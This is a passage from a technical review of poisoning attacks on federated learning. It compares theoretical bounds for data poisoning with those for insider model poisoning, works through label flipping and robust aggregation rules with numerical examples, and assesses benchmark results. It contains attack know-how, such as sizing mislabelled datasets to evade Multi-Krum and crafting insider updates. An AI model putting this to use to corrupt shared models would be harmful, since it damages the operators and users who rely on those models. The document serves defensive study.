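| $\mu$ (mu) | Steepness: how large the gradient must at least be when the model is a given amount worse than the best one |

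The error grows with heterogeneity because a poisoned client can look like an honest client with unusual data. If all honest clients had identical data, $\zeta^2$ would be zero and the server could safely ignore the client that reported 1. A steeper error function reduces the damage because a misleading gradient of a given size shifts the resting point less.

The proof assumes that gradients change smoothly with the parameters, that random sampling of examples adds limited noise to the gradients, and that the error function satisfies the steepness condition everywhere. All convex functions with enough curvature meet this condition, as do some non-convex ones, but it is not known to hold for neural networks in general.

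Farhadkhani and colleagues then show that an existing robust method keeps the error within the same order even against insiders, as long as the compromised share stays well below one half. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which smooths out noise. The server combines these averages with a trimmed mean, which discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

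An example with ten clients shows the effect of trimming. The nine honest ones report 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, which again average 0.5. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the ten values.

| Tenth client | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider, reports 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Insider, sends 5.5 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In both rows the server discards the tenth client's value and the honest 0.1, and losing the 0.1 raises the result. Trimming reduces the insider's effect to that of the outsider but does not reduce the outsider's effect. Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude more generally that defending against insiders is not excessive for someone who only fears poisoned data, since no method could guarantee an error of a lower order against poisoned data.

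However, two errors of the same order can differ by a large factor. With one bad client in ten, the error that Farhadkhani and colleagues guarantee against insiders is more than a hundred times the error that they prove unavoidable under data poisoning. Loose steps in the proofs may account for most of this gap, but the theorems alone do not rule out an insider who does several times as much harm as a data poisoner. The upper and lower limits on the number of rounds needed also differ, by a factor that depends on how unevenly curved the error function is. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that this factor is unavoidable.

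### Poison on one client or a little on each

An outsider might corrupt all the data of a few clients or some of the data of many. Farhadkhani and colleagues cover both with one formula. If $f$ of the $n$ clients have wholly poisoned data, and on each of the others $b$ of $m$ examples are bad, the smallest error that any method can guarantee is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right)$$

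Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ within one client. To reach this error, the clients must trim too. Each client computes a gradient for each of its examples and discards the extreme values before reporting, so the operator would have to change the training program on the phones.

Suppose ten phones hold 100 photographs each, and an outsider can mistag 100 photographs in total. If the outsider mistags every photograph on one phone, the fraction of phones affected, $f/n$, is 0.1, and the damage depends on how much the phones differ from each other. If the outsider mistags ten on each phone, the fraction of each phone's photographs affected, $b/m$, is 0.1, and the damage depends on how varied each phone's collection is. When one user photographs only greyhounds and another only cats, the collections differ greatly from each other but each is uniform,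 so concentrating the bad tags on one phone can do more harm than spreading them out.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that wholly poisoned clients are the greater threat in practice, because clients' data often differ considerably. This is plausible, but the formula supports it only where $\zeta^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$. Where most users have a similar mix of data, a mistagged album could do more harm if many phones each hold a small part of it.

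El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found a different reason for an attacker to spread out. With the same number of flipped labels, an attacker could do more damage by flipping a small share of a large pool of examples than by flipping most of a small pool, because a larger pool lets the attacker pick the examples whose labels matter most. The attacker needs to see the gradients to do this, and an outsider who can't see them would not know which examples to pick.

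### Performance on new data

A model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new data. The difference between its performance on the two is the generalisation error. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) proves that insiders can increase this error more than any data poisoner can.

They study stability, the extent to which the final model depends on any single training example. A training method is stable if replacing one photograph on one honest phone and training again produces a model that performs almost the same as the first on every possible picture. A stable method's performance on new data must be close to its performance on the training data.

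The server in their analysis uses a robust rule called SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging). It looks for the group of $n-f$ updates that agree best with each other, and averages those. Boudou and colleagues assume convex errors and gradients no larger than some constant. Without bad clients, the influence of one example is of the order of $1/(nm)$, where $m$ is the number of examples per client, multiplied by factors for the number and size of the training steps. Bad clients add a further term. With poisoned data, this term is of the order of

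$$\frac{f}{n-f}$$

and with insiders, if they make up at least a third of the clients, it is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

Even the smaller term is large compared with the normal influence of one example, which is 1/1,000 for ten clients with 100 examples each. One poisoned client adds 1/9, so in the worst case a single honest example could matter about a hundred times as much as before. The robust rule causes this because a tiny change in one honest update can make it select a different group of clients. A plain average does not have this problem because it makes no such selection.

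For 15 clients, leaving out the constant factors, the two terms compare as follows.

| Bad clients | Poisoned data | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 |

The insider attack in the proof does extra harm because insiders can send updates that no valid data could produce. Suppose there are 15 clients, five of them insiders, and the model has one parameter. No valid example can produce a gradient above 1 or below −1. Five honest clients send 1, the other five honest clients send −1, and the insiders all send 2. SMEA selects the ten updates with the lowest variance. The ten honest updates have a variance of 1, but the five 2s and the five 1s together have a variance of only 0.25. The server therefore averages the 2s and 1s and gets 1.5, which is more than any valid data could have produced.

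The insiders also watch what the honest clients send. If one honest example changes, they notice the slightly different update and switch to sending an enormous number. SMEA then discards the insiders' updates and averages the honest ones, which nearly cancel out. Changing one example therefore determines whether the model takes a large step in every round or hardly moves. Poisoned clients can't send enormous numbers or react to honest updates, because their own updates stay between −1 and 1 and their data were fixed before training began.

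Boudou and colleagues checked the theory with a simulation that follows the construction in the proofs. It had 15 clients with one example each, a single parameter and five training steps, and they varied the number of bad clients from one to seven. The insiders caused a larger generalisation error than the worst possible data poisoning every time, and the error grew with their number. The error from data poisoning closely matched the calculated limit.

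This confirms the calculations but is only weak evidence about real models. Boudou and colleagues cite several earlier experiments on realistic datasets in which insider attacks lowered test accuracy more than label flipping did. Their proof shows that part of this gap would remain even if data poisoners used the best possible attack, so the crudeness of label flipping cannot explain all of it.

The proof that insiders can do a larger order of harm than outsiders applies only when insiders make up at least a third of the clients. That could happen in a network of three hospitals, but among phones it is hundreds of times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. When one client in a thousand is bad, Boudou and colleagues' strongest lower limit on the harm insiders can do is almost identical to the figure for poisoned data, while their upper limit is about 30 times as high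 (again without constants). The actual harm could be anywhere between these limits, but Boudou and colleagues conjecture that it is close to the lower one, at least when clients use all their data at each step. If they are right, insiders and outsiders hardly differ in this respect at the shares that matter for phone apps.

The analysis also assumes that each client takes one training step per round, whereas real clients take many. Boudou and colleagues expect the same pattern with several steps but have not proved it. For non-convex errors, such as those of neural networks, their upper limits show a similar gap, but they have no matching lower limits.

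### Why the results are compatible

One theorem shows that data poisoning is equivalent to insider attacks, another shows that the unavoidable errors from the two are of the same order, and a third shows a real difference between them. These results don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues asked which final models an attacker can reach. They put no limit on the amount of poisoned data, and the server simply added up the updates. The ten-client example uses the same kind of server but limits the data to values between 0 and 1, and this limit alone accounts for the gap between 0.55 and 1.0.

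The 2024 result of Farhadkhani and colleagues applies to a server that uses a robust rule, and it measures how well the final model fits the honest clients' data. A robust rule lets a bad client shift the rule's output only about as far as the differences between honest clients allow. Poisoned data can already exploit these differences fully, as in the case of the nine zeros and the one, so an insider can increase the damage by at most a constant factor. In the main part of the analysis, honest clients draw fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set that the model could fit too closely, and the question of generalisation does not arise.

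Boudou and colleagues gave each client a fixed set of examples, as a phone or hospital would have, and studied how much more error the model makes on new data than on its training data. This additional error depends on how sharply the model reacts to a single example. An insider can sharpen this reaction with oversized updates and sudden changes of behaviour, even if neither would make the model fit the training data much worse. Total error on new data is the training error plus this additional error, so insiders can still cause more of it than outsiders even when the server is as well protected as possible against bad fit.

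Neither analysis with robust rules covers targeted attacks. The 2022 theorem covers them in principle, because the attacker can choose any target model, including one that fails only on greyhounds. But it requires convex errors and gives no guarantee when the server uses a robust rule. Farhadkhani and colleagues called the comparison for targeted attacks an open problem in 2024, and Boudou and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2026.

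## Indiscriminate poisoning and the damage measured

An indiscriminate attack aims to make the shared model worse on all or most inputs. The animal-photo app, for example, would misidentify dogs, cats and horses more often. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a company might do this to a competitor, since losing even a few points of accuracy would affect most of the competitor's users. An outsider can cause this decline only through training examples, and most research on such attacks uses examples with wrong labels.

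### Flipping labels and adding examples

The simplest method flips every label by a fixed rule. If there are $C$ classes, numbered from 0 to $C-1$, a common rule replaces label $y$ with $C-1-y$, so with ten classes 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) instead moves every label up by one, and 9 becomes 0. The attacker needs no model and can flip the labels once, before training begins.

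A more elaborate method picks the wrong label separately for each example. The attacker trains a stand-in for the shared model on the compromised clients' correctly labelled data, then gives each picture the label to which the stand-in assigns the lowest probability. A picture rated 70 per cent dog, 25 per cent cat, 5 per cent horse and almost 0 per cent goldfish would be labelled "goldfish". Shejwalkar and colleagues call this dynamic label flipping, and the fixed rule static label flipping. Which method did more harm depended on the dataset.

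Both kinds of flipping can do more harm with more data. A client updates the parameters after every batch, so training on a larger dataset moves them further from the model it downloaded. In one of the experiments described below, each client goes through its images five times in batches of ten. An honest client with 20 images takes 10 steps per round, while a client with 2,000 mislabelled images takes 1,000. To get that many images, the attacker pools those from all the compromised clients, makes copies with a little random noise added, and flips the labels of the copies too.

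Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the attack as a search for the poisoned dataset $D'$ that moves the combined update as far as possible:

$$\max_{D'} \; \lVert \bar{\Delta} - \bar{\Delta}(D') \rVert$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of the honest updates, and $\bar{\Delta}(D')$ is what the server computes once the clients with the poisoned dataset join. An earlier technique that optimises the poisoned examples themselves took about ten days on part of MNIST and did little harm. The attack therefore varies only the amount of mislabelled data. Against a plain average, the attacker uses as much as possible. Some robust rules discard the large updates this produces, so the attacker must use less against them.

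### Accuracy lost at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these attacks on three datasets. They dealt out the examples unevenly, so that clients had different mixtures of classes.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Handwritten letters and digits, 62 classes | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | Shopping records, 100 classes |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
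| Examples per honest client | About 20 | 50 | About 37 |
| Clients picked per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Clients in a 0.1% share | 34 | 1 | 5 |

The server used either a plain average or one of three robust rules: the trimmed mean, norm-bounding (which shrinks any update above a fixed length) and Multi-Krum (which keeps the updates closest to the others). The share of compromised clients went up to 10 per cent, but the main results are for the shares considered realistic in the study. The model's accuracy with a plain average was as follows.

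| | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction, and the body contradicts some of them. For FEMNIST, the introduction implies a loss of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, while the results section gives about 5 and 2, so the two sections disagree about which attack does more damage. The reported accuracy without an attack also varies, from 82.3 to 83.4 per cent for FEMNIST and from 81.2 to 85.4 per cent for Purchase.

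The introduction's figures are the better choice for data poisoning because they cover all three datasets and fit better with another of the experiments. The 5-point loss on FEMNIST assumes 20,000 mislabelled images per poisoned client, 1,000 times the average for an honest client. But when Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the size of the poisoned dataset, they found negligible losses at that size with up to 1 per cent of clients compromised, a result closer to a loss of two points than five. It would still be unwise to rely on any of these numbers to within a point or two.

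The figures for model poisoning are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, 0.01 per cent of the clients is a tenth of a client. On FEMNIST it is three or four, and the server has about a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one of them over a whole run. If the server takes a plain average, one enormous update ruins the model, so a loss of 2 or even 10 points looks far too small. This is probably because Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the highest accuracy reached in any round, with and without the attack. If an insider ruins the model in round 300, the measure still includes its accuracy in round 299.

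This measure may understate data poisoning too, since the best round will often follow several rounds without a poisoned client. Chen and colleagues recommend averaging the loss over the last tenth of the rounds, which would show whether the damage lasts.

With any of the three robust rules, no attack caused a loss of more than about 1 point when the attacker controlled a realistic share of clients. Even when that share was 1 per cent, the loss stayed below 1 point in most settings.

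An outsider who uses dynamic label flipping may also have to guess the design of the shared model. In the FEMNIST experiments, the shared model was LeNet, a small image-recognition network. When Shejwalkar and colleagues had the attacker train a different network as a stand-in, the attack did less harm. Static flipping needs no stand-in, so not knowing the design doesn't weaken it.

The simulation for institutions had 50 clients, all taking part in every round. The attacker controlled a small percentage of the customers or patients, and each of these people contributed 100 times the usual amount of data, all of it mislabelled and unchecked by the institutions. Accuracy hardly changed, even under a plain average, whether the attacker's people were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. In the concentrated case, the many honest institutions outweighed the few bad ones. This is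 little reassurance for the Cancer AI Alliance, where one bad institution would be a quarter of the network instead of a fiftieth.

### The arithmetic of small shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small losses among phones to how the server picks clients. The first column below gives the chance that a round of 50 clients includes at least one compromised client, $1-(1-p)^{50}$, where $p$ is the share of clients that are compromised.

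| Compromised share | Rounds with a poisoned client | Poisoned clients per round, on average | Remaining progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.05 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 0.5 | 89% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 5 | −10% |

The last column is a rough illustration that assumes a poisoned update is ten times as long as an honest one and points in exactly the opposite direction. If a share $p$ of the updates is poisoned, a model trained with plain averaging then makes $(1-p)-10p = 1-11p$ of its normal progress over many rounds. At 0.1 per cent progress barely slows, but at 10 per cent the model moves backwards.

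The server received 25,000 updates over the whole FEMNIST run. When 0.1 per cent of clients were poisoned, only about 25 of those updates came from them, and the model usually had many clean rounds to recover after each one.

However, the model is protected mainly by the small share of clients with bad data and the limit on how large an update data can produce, and less by the rarity of poisoned rounds. If 0.1 per cent of Gboard phones held bad data, almost every round of 6,500 phones would include some of them, but only six or seven on average. The model would lose the same fraction of its progress as it would if poisoned rounds were rare, but in small regular amounts instead of occasional larger ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to data poisoning. Larger rounds did help insiders, who face no limit on the size of their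 updates under a plain average, because a single selected insider is enough to damage the model.

### Larger shares and uneven data

Experiments that find serious damage usually assume many more bad clients. *AntiFLipper* (2025), for example, tests defences with 40 per cent of clients flipping all their labels, which is 400 times the maximum share that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. In *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), P V, Gupta and colleagues complain that studies are hard to compare because their datasets, attack settings and ways of dividing the data differ so much.

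The damage insiders do rises steeply with the share of clients they control. *XFED* (2026) describes a model-poisoning attack on the Purchase data with 10,000 clients, of which the server picks 100 per round. Even with a robust aggregation rule, accuracy fell by 22 points when the attacker controlled 5 per cent of clients and by 73 points at 20 per cent.

Label flipping should do less harm at such shares, because the correct labels are usually still in the majority. Suppose all clients hold similar pictures in equal numbers, and 30 per cent of clients flip their labels by a fixed rule. Then 70 per cent of the dog pictures are still labelled "dog" and 30 per cent share the same wrong label. A model that fits the pooled data well will give "dog" a probability of about 70 per cent for a new dog picture, so it will still choose the right label. Accuracy could therefore hold up until nearly half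 the clients are poisoned, although real training is noisy and accuracy may fall earlier.

*BRFID* (2026) reports an extreme case in which correct labels outweighed flipped ones. Three clients each trained 100 decision trees to detect attacks on computer networks, and the combined model took a majority vote of all 300. One client flipped up to 60 per cent of its labels. Its own accuracy fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, but the combined accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 percentage points, because the other clients' 200 trees consistently outvoted its 100. Voting is safer than averaging parameters because even a badly trained tree has only one vote.

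The majority argument does not hold when a few clients have most of the examples of some class. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which tests a targeted attack, malicious clients relabelled pictures of circles as donuts. Under a plain average, this had little effect unless they relabelled most of the circles in the system. When 30 per cent of clients were malicious, they happened to hold 64.3 per cent of the circles, and the shared model classified 12.6 per cent of new circles as donuts.

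Peng, Li and colleagues studied the effect of uneven data on indiscriminate attacks more directly in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024). Ten clients took part in every round, and one of them had poisoned labels but followed the training procedure correctly. Its labels were poisoned by either the fixed rule or a dynamic one based on the current shared model, which an ordinary outsider could not see. With similar data on all clients, most models stayed close to their normal accuracy, though a simple model trained with a plain average on MNIST did visibly worse. A mildly uneven split also did little harm in most cases. But when each client held only one class, accuracy fell clearly under every aggregation rule.

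This last case exaggerates the power of label flipping. With ten clients and ten classes, the poisoned client holds the only training examples of its class. Even if the server had identified and excluded this client, the model would still have been unable to recognise that class, which makes up about a tenth of the test images. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from missing data, which no aggregation rule can replace.

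Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage under a plain average. If a share $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient, averaged over a long training run, is at most of the order of

$$\delta^2 A^2$$

where $A$ is the greatest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that honest average. A gradient of zero would mean that training had reached a point where small changes no longer help, so a lower limit is better. In their simple image model, $A$ cannot grow indefinitely because the attacker changes only the labels. Reducing the share from 10 to 0.1 per cent lowers the limit by a factor of 10,000 if $A$ stays the same. This says nothing exact about accuracy, but it fits the pattern of clear damage in some experiments with one poisoned client in ten and very little with one in a thousand.

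The corresponding limits for robust rules grow as clients' data differ more, because those rules may discard honest clients with unusual data. When each client held data from one class, the plain average was the most accurate rule that Peng and colleagues tested, although it also lost accuracy.

### Dataset size and weight

Shejwalkar and colleagues report negligible losses under a plain average, even when 10 per cent of clients are poisoned and each poisoned client holds up to 100 times the average amount of data. However, they later describe the losses under this rule as "non-trivial and dataset dependent".

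The negligible losses are surprising if the server weights updates by the number of examples, as in the original method of McMahan and colleagues. In a round of 50 clients, one client with 100 times the usual data would have 100/149, or 67 per cent, of the total weight, and five such clients would have 92 per cent. A model seems unlikely to stay accurate under those conditions for hundreds of rounds, so the server in these experiments probably gave every client the same weight. A larger dataset could then do harm only by making the client's own update larger.

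A small share of compromised clients could have much more influence if clients were weighted by the amount of data they hold. The following table shows the share of all data that would be poisoned if each poisoned client held 100 times as much data as an honest one.

| Compromised share of clients | Poisoned share of all data |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |

An attacker with 1 per cent of clients would have as many examples as all the others combined, so the other clients' majority would no longer protect the model. The reassuring results for small shares of clients therefore apply to servers that weight clients equally or limit how much data each may contribute. Chen and colleagues describe weighting by data size as part of the standard averaging rule, which most of the platforms they list use.

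### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out to compare poisoning attacks and defences under the same conditions. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security.) They object that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only small numbers of malicious clients, which leaves the effect of larger groups unclear. They also wrongly describe that study as covering only model poisoning.

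The benchmark combines 15 attacks with 17 defences on two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. It runs each combination with two training methods and with both similar and uneven data across clients, for a total of 2,040 settings. Clients report after every step in one method and after several passes over their data in the other. All clients take part in every round, and the server weights them equally.

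Eight of the attacks are model poisoning by insiders. Only two, label flipping and BadNets, are purely data poisoning. BadNets is a backdoor attack that adds a mark to some training images and labels them as the attacker chooses. The other five combine poisoned data with tampering in the training or the update, so they also require an insider, although Zhang and colleagues count them as data poisoning in their results. The table gives the average accuracy across the defences, training methods and data splits. Sign flipping, included for comparison, is an insider attack that reverses the direction of the honest update.

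| | No attack | Label flipping | BadNets | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1% | 91.5% | 94.2% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.2% | 70.1% | 69.7% | 54.2% |

Data poisoning lowered accuracy by between 1 and 4 points, and sign flipping lowered it by 37 and 17. But the two data attacks were not designed to lower overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues mention random and inverse label flipping, which would be indiscriminate, but test only the targeted version, in which the attacker gives a chosen class a chosen wrong label. The other data attack, a backdoor, is meant to keep accuracy on ordinary images as high as possible.

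The same problem affects their test of larger shares, which raised the number of malicious clients on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50. Accuracy fell by 15 to 35 per cent under three insider attacks but hardly changed under three backdoor attacks, of which only BadNets uses data alone. This is good evidence that backdoors can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged even when nearly half the clients are malicious. We can't infer from it what would happen if the same 24 clients flipped every label they had.

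The role of heterogeneity also remains unclear from the benchmark. Nearly all the insider attacks did more harm when clients' data differed, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend for data poisoning. They also split the data much less unevenly than Peng and colleagues, who saw the clearest damage when each client held only one class.

Few studies have measured indiscriminate data poisoning at shares between 1 and 10 per cent with random selection of clients and weighting by data size. Chen and colleagues have built a test framework that could help fill this gap. It includes label flipping, picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, and simulates slow phones and poor connections as well as uneven data. So far they have published only its backdoor results, because those for indiscriminate attacks were incomplete.

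## Why indiscriminate poisoning makes updates diverge

During training, a large error on an example moves a model's parameters further than a small one. Once a model works reasonably well, its errors are mostly small on correctly labelled examples but large on examples with flipped labels, because it predicts the correct label rather than the flipped one. A client with many flipped labels therefore tends to send a larger update than other clients, and in a different direction.

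### The error on a flipped label

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and one feature, $x$, and estimates the probability that a picture shows a dog as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wx}}$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat. The usual measure of error is $-\log p$ when the label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is 0. Since $p$ changes with $w$ at the rate $p(1-p)x$, the gradients for the two labels are

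$$y=1:\; -\frac{1}{p}\, p(1-p)x = (p-1)x \qquad\qquad y=0:\; \frac{1}{1-p}\, p(1-p)x = px$$

Both equal $(p-y)x$, the one-parameter case of the formula given earlier for the simple animal-photo model.

If the model gives a picture of a dog with $x=1$ a probability of 0.9 of being a dog, the gradient with the correct label is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. With the flipped label it is 0.9 − 0 = +0.9, which is nine times as large and has the opposite sign. Training moves $w$ against the gradient, so the correctly labelled example raises $w$ a little and the flipped one lowers it nine times as much.

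Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive the same difference for the last layer of a neural network, which has one output per class. For a picture of a dog in a model with three classes, it might look like this:

| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
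| Error with the label "dog" | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.03 | 0.13 |
| Error with the label "cat" | +0.90 | −0.93 | +0.03 | 1.29 |

The flipped label makes the error about ten times as long (measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and nearly reverses its direction. The entry for horses stays the same, so the poison changes only the entries for the two classes involved. The effect is less clear in earlier layers, because their errors are mixtures of the errors in later layers and because these layers mostly pick out features that many classes share.

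### How the gap grows during training

A poisoned gradient in the one-parameter model is $p/(1-p)$ times as long as an honest one. This ratio rises quickly as the model improves.

| Probability given to the right answer | Honest gradient | Poisoned gradient | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 1 |
| 0.70 | −0.30 | +0.70 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.90 | 9 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.99 | 99 |

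In the first rounds, when the model's predictions are close to random, gradients from honest and poisoned clients differ only in direction. Later, honest clients' gradients shrink because the model already fits most of their data, while poisoned clients' gradients stay large because their labels still contradict the model's predictions on nearly every image. In tests where 10 or 30 per cent of clients relabelled one class as another, Jebreel and colleagues found that the gradients for those two classes stayed larger than the others throughout training.

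A client takes many steps per round, so its update also depends on how fast its error shrinks. Suppose two clients start at $p=0.9$, where $w$ is about 2.20, and subtract the full gradient five times. The honest client's $w$ rises by 0.43 to 2.62, while the poisoned client's falls by 3.14 to −0.94, which gives the dog a probability of only 28 per cent. The poisoned client's steps get shorter because its copy of the model is learning the wrong label.

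The gap also depends on how many clients hold flipped labels. Let a share $q$ of otherwise identical clients be poisoned, and let the server take a plain average. Training then comes to rest where the honest and poisoned gradients cancel:

$$(1-q)(1-p) = q\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-q$$

If 1 per cent of clients are poisoned, the model settles at a probability of 0.99 for the correct label, and a poisoned gradient is 99 times as long as an honest one. If 30 per cent are poisoned, it settles at 0.7 and the ratio is only 2.3. A few poisoned clients are therefore easy to recognise by the length of their updates but do little harm, while a large group does more harm and is harder to recognise. Real models are less certain about many correctly labelled pictures, so the actual ratios will be smaller.

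### Norm bounding, trimmed mean and Krum on seven updates

Suppose seven clients each send an update for one parameter. Six are honest and send +0.04, +0.08, +0.10, +0.11, +0.13 and +0.14, which average +0.10. The seventh has flipped labels and sends −0.90. The plain average of all seven is (0.60 − 0.90) / 7 = −0.043, so the parameter decreases even though all six honest updates would increase it.

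**Norm bounding** shrinks every update longer than a limit $\tau$ to that length and leaves its direction alone:

$$\Delta \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\; \lVert\Delta\rVert/\tau)}$$

With a limit of 0.15, the poisoned update becomes −0.15 and the average rises to +0.064. The operator has to choose the limit. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a model on handwritten digits from 3,383 people and found that in most rounds 90 per cent of honest updates had a length below 2. A limit of 3 had almost no effect on the model's ordinary accuracy.

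**The trimmed mean**, already used in the ten-client example, drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values and averages the rest, where $m$ is the number of bad clients it allows for. With $m=1$, it drops −0.90 and +0.14, and the other five values average +0.092. In a model with many parameters, it may drop different clients' values for different parameters.

**Krum** scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours (here four), then keeps the whole update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. The scores below are multiplied by 10,000 for legibility.

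| Update | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 182 | 54 | 30 | 23 | 39 | 62 | 38,641 |

Krum picks +0.11. **Multi-Krum** sets that update aside, scores the rest again, picks another, and averages its picks. It keeps fewer than $n-2m-2$ updates, so here it keeps two, +0.11 and +0.10. In a round of 50 clients, one of them bad, it could keep 45.

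The next table adds a milder attack, in which the poisoned client sends −0.10.

| Rule | Result if the poisoned client sends −0.90 | Result if it sends −0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.043 | +0.071 |
| Norm bounding | +0.064 | +0.071 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.092 | +0.092 |
| Krum | +0.110 | +0.110 |
| Multi-Krum | +0.105 | +0.105 |

Norm bounding does not stop the milder attack, because it lets through any update of ordinary length, whatever its direction. The other rules compare the updates with each other and exclude the poisoned one in both cases. Krum and Multi-Krum need a lot of computation to do this, because they calculate the distance between every pair of updates. A Gboard round of 6,500 phones would have about 21 million pairs, whereas norm bounding measures each update once.

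### More flipped data, more damage, more visibility

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how the amount of mislabelled data affects these rules on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset, where an honest client had 23.7 images on average. As they gave a poisoned client more mislabelled images, its update grew longer, the resulting model made larger errors on correctly labelled data, and the poisoned updates shifted the trimmed mean further.

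Multi-Krum, by contrast, accepted most of the poisoned updates with about 10 mislabelled images per poisoned client, but discarded most of them once the number rose slightly above 23.7. The number of training steps probably explains much of this. With the batches of ten and five passes described earlier, 10 images meant 5 steps per round and 24 images meant 15. A poisoned client that takes as many steps as an honest one moves its model further, because each of its errors is larger. With a third of the steps, its update can resemble an honest one.

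To find how much poisoned data does the most harm against Multi-Krum, Shejwalkar and colleagues tried datasets between half and three times the average size, ten times each, and reported the most harmful. The effective ones were all close to the average size. This search overstates what an outsider could achieve, because an outsider never learns which updates the server has accepted and may not know which rule it uses.

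A large mislabelled dataset still helps an attacker against norm bounding, because the server shortens the update but does not change its harmful direction. However, such attacks had a substantial effect only when the attacker controlled a large share of clients, such as 10 per cent.

### Are indiscriminate attacks easier to detect?

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues state that untargeted attacks are easier to detect because they reduce the model's overall performance. A review, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), likewise describes backdoors as harder to detect than label flipping, since a model with a backdoor works normally until an input contains the attacker's mark.

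This argument is about the accuracy of the finished model. The derivation above adds a second signal, divergence between updates, which the server can see during training unless it uses secure aggregation. Either check can detect an attack that the other misses.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) cites a contrary report that untargeted attacks are harder to detect than targeted ones, but this concerns model poisoning, in which an insider can shape the update directly. In Mimic, one of the attacks the paper tests, every malicious client sends a copy of an honest client's update. An outsider can't access these updates or send a copy.

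### A loss of a few points

Falling accuracy is a warning only if the operator knows how accurate the model should be, and Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that operators know this. On FEMNIST, they give the model's accuracy as 85 per cent without an attack and typically 78 to 82 per cent under one.

With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 85 per cent, the standard error is only about 0.4 points, so a three-point drop would be clear when compared with an earlier version trained on clean data. That comparison may not be possible, because a new app has no earlier version and an established app's earlier versions may all have been poisoned.

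This objection refutes the claim that indiscriminate attacks are easy to detect, but not the claim that they are easier to detect than targeted ones. A targeted attack would leave the accuracy close to 85 per cent, so the same operator would have even less to notice. The operator can also still check whether updates diverge, since comparing clients with each other in one round doesn't require knowing the attainable accuracy. Divergence is probably the more useful signal at the small shares considered realistic for phones, where the losses were a point or two.

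### Honest clients with unusual data

An error can be large because the label is wrong or because the picture is unusual. Suppose the animal model gives a correctly labelled greyhound only a 0.1 probability of being a dog. The gradient is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, the same magnitude as the gradient from the flipped label at the start of this section, so the greyhound owner's update stands out even though her tags are correct.

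Robust rules can then do harm even without an attack. If an honest client that sends −0.30 replaces the poisoned one among the seven, the correct average is +0.043, which is what a plain average gives. The trimmed mean still gives +0.092 and Multi-Krum +0.105, because both exclude the unusual client.

How much accuracy this loses depends on the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 1,000 clients and trained without any attacker. A plain average, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, and Multi-Krum reached 86.2 per cent. Krum, which uses only one client's update per round, reached 46.9 per cent.

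Peng and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem about poisoned labels. They call an aggregation rule $\rho$-robust if its output always satisfies

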